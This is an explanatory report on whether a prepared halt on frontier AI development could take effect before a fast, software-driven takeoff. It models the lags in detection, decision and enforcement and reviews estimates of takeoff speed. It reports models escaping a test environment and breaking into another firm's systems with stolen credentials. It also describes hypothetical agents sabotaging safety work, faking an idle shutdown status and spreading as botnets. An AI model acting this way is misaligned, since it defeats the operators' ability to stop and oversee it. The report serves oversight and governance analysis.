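# Can a standby halt on frontier AI act before a fast takeoff?

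## What a standby halt is and why its speed matters

A standby halt is a stop on frontier AI development that governments or companies prepare but use only if they need it. Development continues until someone gives the order. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The preparation is partly legal (who may give the order), partly technical (how to stop the computers, and how outsiders can check that they have stopped) and partly organisational (who is on call, and whom they phone).

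The idea of a standby halt gained wide support in 2026, when staff and then heads of rival developers warned that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. In a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far superhuman ability within months or less. If this is possible, a halt has to be lawful and also quick enough to take effect before the takeoff is complete.

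### Models, chips and the first users

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text, code and practice tasks through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. One training run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference use the same computing power, or "compute" (chips, data centres and electricity), and a company can shift much of it from one use to the other.

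A model's weights are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Closing the data centre where the model first ran does not affect copies elsewhere.

A company's staff can use a new model as soon as training has gone far enough, while the public release waits for safety tests and product work. This use inside the company is called internal deployment, and some models never leave that stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's disclosure, quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the other was a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. An outsider who watched only product launches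 would not have known that the prototype existed.

A company can use such a model for AI research, which consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. Each better model speeds up work on the next, in a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. If progress accelerates this way through software alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Models of takeoff speed give different estimates of how long one would last. The loop doesn't require a product launch, a new building or any other step that a government would notice by default.

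### Ready now, used later

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks the current path of AI development will probably lead to human extinction, has done the most to distinguish preparing for a halt from halting. MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026, a plain-language version of a May 2025 paper, uses "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI projects and verify that none continued elsewhere. A "halt" is what follows if someone uses the switch, so countries could build the switch without agreeing to a halt. MIRI thinks building it should be uncontroversial, since people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary can still want the ability to order one.

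MIRI regards a global halt as the only sufficient response to the current situation, and thinks the off switch should be built if a halt is politically out of reach for now. In its outline, a disaster that governments recognise as a warning could trigger a short domestic or international pause, giving time to set up a lasting moratorium. MIRI adds that such a warning may not come before the calamity, so governments might have to act without one.

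A standby halt differs from an immediate pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. An immediate pause doesn't require detecting a runaway process first. A standby halt keeps the benefits of continued development for as long as development seems safe, but it has to work at short notice.

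A standby halt would stop training runs for new frontier models. It would also stop automated AI research, in which AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using tools) devise changes to training methods, write the code and test it. Customers could still use existing models. MIRI would allow many AI activities even during a long moratorium, such as work on narrow systems for biological and medical problems.

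It is hard to separate the work a halt should stop from the work it should allow. An agent looking for a better training algorithm and a chatbot explaining a tax form are both doing inference, possibly on the same chips. If an order ended only training, the agents could keep searching for better algorithms, and the company could use the results as soon as training resumed. Ending all inference would stop the agents but also cut off every customer. To spare customers, inspectors would need a way to tell from outside the company what it is using a model for. Building that takes time, and using it may also slow the halt once it is ordered.

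### The three lags

Three delays stand between the start of a dangerous development and its end.

- **Detection lag** runs from the start of the development to its recognition by someone able to act.
- **Decision lag** runs from that recognition to a binding order to stop.
- **Enforcement lag** runs from the order to the actual end of the forbidden work.

Their sum is the reaction time, and a standby halt works only if

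detection lag + decision lag + enforcement lag < time available,

where the time available starts at the same moment as the detection lag and ends when a halt can no longer work.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company needs 14 days to realise that its automated research is accelerating out of control, the authorities need 10 days to issue an order, and technicians need 3 days to carry it out. The total reaction time is 27 days. If 60 days are available, the halt succeeds with 33 days to spare. If only 21 days are available, the halt fails, and better shutdown equipment would not prevent this, because detection and decision alone take 24 days.

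A government that starts with nothing must add a fourth term to the sum, the time to write the law, install the monitoring and train the people. MIRI expects that building the infrastructure could take years, and a delay that long would by itself make a halt too late for a takeoff that lasts months. The purpose of preparation is to finish this work before a halt is needed.

Both the time a halt takes and the time available for it are hard to measure. People can time a decision or a shutdown in a rehearsal, but a runaway process may have no clear starting date. If agents take over a little more of the research each month, it may be clear only afterwards which month mattered. The time available is even harder to measure, because nobody has observed a fast takeoff.

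### When a halt no longer works

The deadline in the test is the last moment at which a correct order, promptly obeyed by every human who receives it, would still end the dangerous work. That could come well before anyone gets hurt or any damage is visible.

One way to reach it is for operators to lose control of their own data centres. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how this might begin. AI agents doing development work could sabotage safety efforts and set up an unauthorised internal deployment, or write malware that gets into the development infrastructure. Dangerous capabilities would then grow unchecked on the developer's own servers. An operator in that position could send the shutdown command and see the machines listed as idle while they were still running. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a halt must protect the staff's ability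 to switch off their own equipment as well as the authority to give the order.

Copies running beyond reach are another. The Hugging Face incident was similar but milder: the models found an unknown vulnerability, got onto the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter another firm's production systems. Nolan describes an intrusion, not copied weights running on somebody else's machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of stronger models with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. An order to a handful of companies would not reach the owners of those computers, most of whom would not know they were involved.

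The spread of knowledge can also weaken a halt. A halt aimed at large data centres is effective only while dangerous work requires them. MIRI therefore wants to restrict the publication of algorithmic improvements that would let someone build superintelligence with far less compute. Once such an improvement spreads, the same halt covers less of the danger. It also covers less if a rival outside the halt is close behind. In these cases the halt weakens gradually, and the "time available" is the time until it is too weak to be useful.

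### Who has asked for the option

The broadest call came from inside the companies, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of 28 July. Its single request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. They cite a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also say that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

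The number of signers kept rising. Late on 28 July, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 1,134, of whom 867 gave their names; 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The letter's own page later showed 1,171, and Willison gives 1,324. The signers are a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, passes on an estimate of 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The seniority of some signers partly makes up for their small numbers. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

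The letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) was less accurate, reporting that the signers had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some do want more than the letter requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that survival requires coordinating to slow the race. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, came closest to describing a standby halt by wishing for the trust and infrastructure to enact a slowdown or even an indefinite ban "on short notice".

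Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft, and one of his complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, is about timing. The signers want time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but Soares thinks human security measures are futile once recursive self-improvement starts in earnest. If he is right, that time runs out early in a takeoff, and tools that take effect midway through would be too late. The letter doesn't specify how quickly the tools must take effect.

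Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September 2026. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but noted that the details needed work. The essay proposes outside evaluators embedded in each company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei wants slower progress, which goes further than the July letter, but he specifies that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The headline over Berkowitz's (2026) timeline of these statements, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests a stop that the essay does not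 propose.

AI companies are calling for pacing rather than a pause partly because, as Martin sees it in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the industry shares a fatalistic belief that if someone can invent the technology, someone will, which makes an indefinite pause look impractical. He also describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the two companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would expose a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules bent to suit the firms they govern. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would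 stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The speed limits he proposed to prevent full recursive self-improvement would be standing rules, not an emergency stop.

Governments joined the debate on 21 September, at the opening of the United Nations' annual high-level week. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States or China. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported a demand for "binding safety measures", but the word "binding" does not appear in the call. The leaders call on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international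 institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

They do not mention a pause or a power to order one. Shared incident reports could shorten the detection lag. Testing before deployment would help less if "deployment" means public release, because a company could already be using the model for its own research. If an institution convenes states when a model crosses a threshold, the decision lag would begin with a meeting. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the statement and asked for more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until the research to make it safe exists. Brakel also wants countries to invest meanwhile in the verification hardware that a later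 agreement between the United States and China would need.

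## Estimating how long a software-driven takeoff would last

The time available for a halt depends mainly on how fast AI could improve once it does most of its own research. Researchers estimate this with growth models borrowed from economics. They find that a takeoff lasting months is quite possible, but so is no takeoff at all.

### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement works by enlarging a company's research workforce. AI systems that do research find better training methods, better data, and code that gets more work out of each chip. The same chips can then run more of these systems, or faster or more capable ones, which look for the next improvements. Better chips would help too, but they take years to design, make and install, whereas a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Estimates of the fastest takeoffs therefore hold the stock of chips fixed.

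Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of people frontier developers now employ. The calculation assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's models.

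Twenty million AI researchers running on one company's chips would duplicate each other's work, wait to run experiments, and soon run out of easy discoveries. Progress therefore wouldn't necessarily be thousands of times faster.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the effective amount of research labour, human or AI. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of a larger workforce: doubling E multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or proportional improvement per unit of time:

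(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

If the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Under full automation the workforce doesn't stay the same size, because E depends on A. Suppose better software means that each AI researcher needs half as much computing power. The same chips then run twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Better software might instead make the researchers more capable without making them more numerous. In that case proportionality is an extra assumption, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable. Substituting kA for E gives

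(1/A) dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so r is above 1 when λ is larger than β.

In plain terms, r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. With r at 1.4, one doubling of effort yields 1.4 doublings of software, and therefore 1.4 doublings of the automated workforce, so the loop produces more effort than went in.

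### A worked example

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages across three subfields of AI research, so λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

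To make the growth rate ten times higher, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the durations as a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Written out, the series looks like this.

| Doubling of software | Length (months) | Months since full automation | Pace afterwards (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
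| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. More than half the period passes before the pace has doubled, while the last three doublings of software take about two months in total. Continuing the series forever gives a total of about 19 months, at which point the equation yields infinitely good software. That is impossible, so the model must fail at some unknown point before then.

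### How well anyone knows r

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill, who compared past growth in research labour with past progress in three subfields. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which are meant to contain the true value with 90% probability, are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1.

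If β stays at 1.01 but λ is lowered to 0.62, r is about 0.61, which is inside the widest interval. Each doubling then takes 31% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about twelve and a half years instead of 17 months. The historical data don't rule out either case.

Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the estimates might be systematically wrong. The main reason they might be too high is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from this growth, or from ideas that work well only with more computing power. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives much larger gains at large scale than at small scale. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would lose this help, and r would be lower than the historical figure.

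On the other hand, most estimates count only improvements to the main training run, leaving out what companies gain afterwards through further training and better tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace an exceptional one. Both omissions would make the estimates of r too low.

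Other problems could bias the figure in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their result depends on how the field is defined. Existing estimates of r also use training efficiency, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than software doubling every few weeks.

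### Forethought's simulations

A single example can't show how the uncertainties combine. Davidson and Houlden tried to do this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), using a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity at random from a set range, works out the path of progress that follows, and repeats this many times. The share of paths with a given outcome is then its estimated probability. (Davidson is also one of the 22 authors of the Chan paper, so the two analyses aren't independent.)

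The simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. Chips stay fixed from then on, and three quantities largely determine what happens.

One input is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as the company deploys the system. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers who were asked about this directly gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 times for software progress. Other methods gave 15, 21 and 28, and Forethought chose a lower median to be conservative.

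Another parameter is r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. Forethought reaches the median by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubles this to 2.8 because efficiency gains also increase capability, raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, and cuts it to 3 because experimental computing power would stop growing. It then lowers the figure to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new, larger machines to invent algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation arrives. Each step is defensible, but progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below, and the median is close enough to 1 that a slightly different view of any step would change the result.

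The last of the three is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits, since matching a top scientist will always take some minimum amount of computing power. Forethought guesses that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of efficiency would remain, each equal to about a year of progress at recent rates. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit.

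Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software-driven takeoff would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into less than four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" includes the recent contributions of both chips and software. Because Forethought attributes half to each, software alone would have to deliver six ordinary years of software progress to count as three years of AI progress. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph coherent, from ChatGPT, but the takeoff would start with AI that already matched human researchers at AI research.

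Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers, but two variants give some idea of how robust they are. Including the time needed to train new models barely changed the results. When Forethought assumed that AI would speed up research gradually over five years before full automation, the chance of more than ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because that version also uses higher values for r and for the distance to the limits.

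Forethought's median case is fast mainly because of an initial jump in speed, whereas the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' worked example comes entirely from compounding, with no jump. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold jump immediately cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Compounding adds very little after that. With r at 1.2 and Forethought's other median values, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the one before, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit.

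Much of this difference comes from λ. The average of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes software improve more than two and a half times as fast, which is surprising if researchers get in each other's way. Forethought's equivalent median, after allowing for fixed chips, is 0.3. With that value in the worked example, and r and the first doubling unchanged, reaching a tenfold pace takes about six years instead of 17 months. It also takes about 40 doublings of software, which may be more than are possible. So r determines whether research accelerates, but estimating how long a government would have also requires λ and the size of the initial jump.

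### From Automated Coder to superhuman AI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, measures takeoff between capability milestones. The first is Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group wrote in the week after the July open letter, gives team members' median forecasts for this milestone. They range from 2027 to 2030, each with substantial uncertainty.

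In the same text, the AI Futures Project uses 1.5 years "for the sake of example" as the time from Automated Coder to "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figure is part of an illustration of how risk assessors might set a monthly limit, not a forecast, and the project says in that passage that it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. The figure also assumes that development runs at full speed.

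The figure is close to the 17 months in the worked example, but the two periods start and end at different points. The Automated Coder milestone comes before full automation of research, because somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Forethought compared its model with the group's earlier *AI 2027* forecast and gave about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than that scenario's median.

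### What could slow the loop

In computer chips, farming and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers. AI research should also have diminishing returns, which β accounts for in the equation. The usual reply is that an automated workforce would grow much faster than a human one, so the number of researchers could increase faster than the problems get harder. Historical estimates of r weakly support this reply.

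It is harder to estimate how long r would stay above 1. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, according to Forethought's summary of their 2025 argument. In the worked example, the acceleration would then end after about 11 months, with progress roughly two and a half times as fast as at the start. That would be disruptive, but not a fast takeoff. Forethought expects at least several orders of magnitude, mainly because of a comparison with the brain. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought supposes that the first fully automated researcher would need 10²⁸, which leaves a factor of 10,000 before AI learns as efficiently as people do. It then adds 4 to 10 further orders of magnitude for ways of improving on the brain. This part involves a lot of guesswork, and Forethought concedes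 that the gains would be far larger than any on record. The best documented case is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

**Computing power for experiments.** New training methods have to be tested on chips, and in a software-only takeoff the number of chips doesn't grow. The pace of progress therefore depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Forethought assumes it can do so fairly well. In its median case, 900 times the labour on the same chips counts as 30 times the research input. If research instead needed labour and chips in nearly fixed proportions, most of the extra labour would be idle.

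Chan and colleagues report that the limited data in Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. More efficient algorithms alone don't remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor, so experiments remain the same share of the total.

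But experiments may not have to grow in this way. Researchers already predict how large models will perform by extrapolating from very small ones, and an automated workforce could get better at it. AI researchers told the *AI 2027* team that they expected to work 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, a much smaller slowdown than a strict bottleneck would cause. That is only their opinion, and Chan and colleagues think only more data can settle the question. Of all the constraints on a takeoff, the need for larger experiments seems the most likely to stop it altogether, and the companies hold the records that would show whether it could.

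A shortage of training data might have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This matters less for AI research than for most fields, because an agent can change a program, run it, and learn from the result without any human text.

Long training runs could slow a takeoff. A frontier run can take three months or more, but in the worked example the third doubling takes less than three months. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17, and progress would never exceed one and a half times its original pace.

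Companies can get around this by improving an existing model with further training, putting several improvements into one run, or using efficiency gains to shorten the run. Forethought's retraining variant models the last option. Whenever progress doubles in speed, the simulated company gives up one doubling of software to halve the length of its training runs. The chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 57%. This result assumes that runs can keep getting shorter, and Chan and colleagues don't know how far that is true.

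Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026) examines the time between rounds of research theoretically. The growth equation is continuous, which means each improvement contributes to further research as soon as someone finds it. With a fixed minimum interval between rounds, progress can still accelerate from one round to the next, but software can no longer become infinitely good in a finite time. The times near the end of the table are the most likely to be too short.

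If a tenth of the time in a research project goes to work that only people can do, the project can never run more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. If the share is a twentieth, the limit is twenty times. Limits like these allow Forethought's median estimate of an eightfold speed-up, but they would prevent much of the compounding that follows.

The obvious candidate is judgement about which problems to work on and which results to trust. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked at it in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.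 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Companies can train a model intensively where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is much harder where success is vague or slow to appear.

Anthropic gives two answers to this in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of its own automation. The first is that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its Claude models do well. The second is that judgement seems to be improving like other skills. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy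 of Claude did the grading. A July 2026 theoretical paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek adds that automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, if it advanced fast enough. No one has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

### Hours and days

Earlier writers discussed much shorter takeoffs. Luuk (2026) collects the standard passages in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea in the 1960s, wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion, but the passage gives no timescale. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a fast takeoff as one that takes "minutes, hours, or days". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of self-improvement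 reaching superintelligence in "weeks or less". Forethought notes that in 2013 he allowed for anything from seconds to years.

If takeoff took hours, a standby halt that depended on human decisions would be useless. The newer models give longer times because they start from the measured pace of current AI research, in which software efficiency takes months to double, and because they assume the hardware stays fixed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote before this pace could be measured.

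The growth equation doesn't quite rule out the older picture. If nothing interrupted the worked example, the doubling time would fall to one day after about 18 doublings, and all later doublings would fit into less than a week. But that would require r to stay at its starting value through a 300,000-fold improvement in software, and each new generation of AI to finish training within hours. Forethought thinks even 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a major paradigm shift. So a halt that began early in a takeoff would probably have months to work with, while one that began late might have days.

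Luuk has a more general argument against very fast takeoffs. Greater intelligence helps an agent choose which hypothesis to test but doesn't make the test run faster. In his simulations, each test took 100 times as long in a physical setting as in a digital one, and even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis to test took about 95 times as long to finish in the physical setting. The argument applies well to new drugs or materials. It is much less reassuring about AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers, and Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work.

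### How far automation has come

All these estimates start at or near full automation, which no company has reached. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would have without it, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

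A newer figure, more relevant to takeoff, is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's September report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google have told METR that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work. AI still needs help, and OpenAI's own tests include research bugs that GPT-6 fails to find but experienced people can find in hours or days.

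It is hard to turn higher output into faster progress, because researchers who work four times as fast still share the same chips. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares widely differing estimates of how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Its author guesses about five times, and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, and the author converts this to a speedup of about 40 times, which he or she considers far too high. The estimates differ over how much experimental computing power limits progress, the same dispute as before, but here it affects how much AI is thought to be speeding up progress now.

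In the autumn METR tried to measure the pace directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

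Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the speedup as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate rests mostly on scores for well-specified tasks. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had said in an August report that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

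METR tentatively attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of model capabilities to April 2024, about when developers began to train models to reason at length. AI was writing very little of their code at the time.

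The table above shouldn't be used to predict how soon Anthropic's doubled pace will reach ten times the original. In the table, a doubling falls between the second and third rows, less than eight months before that point. But the table starts from full automation and a fixed supply of chips, while Anthropic still has human researchers directing the work and keeps adding chips. A single doubling is compatible with r above 1, but also with one large gain from better tools, after which progress continues steadily at the new rate.

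In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), Cunningham and colleagues propose a sharper test, based on whether AI has reached "self-sustaining acceleration". At that point, progress would continue to speed up even if an AI company stopped adding people, chips and other outside inputs. A software intelligence explosion requires such acceleration. Chan and colleagues use this analysis to conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

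Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is only as reliable as that assumption, but the speed-up did surprise people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates Forethought uses, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is the part of its report that would help most in judging whether the acceleration will compound, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted it.

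## Detecting the danger inside a company

A halt can't begin until someone with the power to act recognises the danger. The danger might be research that accelerates by itself, or AI agents that escape their operators' control inside the company's own systems. Accelerating research is a gradual trend, so people can detect it only by collecting and interpreting measurements. Loss of control involves a specific event, which a log may record.

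A company needs to watch for both a sharp speed-up in research and agents escaping their limits, because either can happen without the other. Security software that spots stolen passwords, for example, doesn't measure the pace of research. Research could speed up while every agent does as instructed, and a halt would then give time for safety work and for governments to catch up. Agents could also escape their limits while research continues at an ordinary pace, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. If both happen together, the company has less time to act, and the agents may be interfering with its monitoring.

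### Why outsiders find out last

When a company releases a model to the public, outsiders can gather evidence about it without the company's cooperation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, analysis by outside researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors as sources. Internal deployment produces none of these. Internal versions also often lack the public product's safeguards, and they may have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or launching training runs. The models most likely to drive a takeoff are therefore the hardest for outsiders to see.

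Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues agree and add that current reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which indicators a company must report.

Regulators also face a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands the details. Kwon and Casper point out that with an internal model, establishing authority requires knowing how much computing power went into training, what the model can do, and what the company uses it for, but the regulator can't demand those facts until it has authority.

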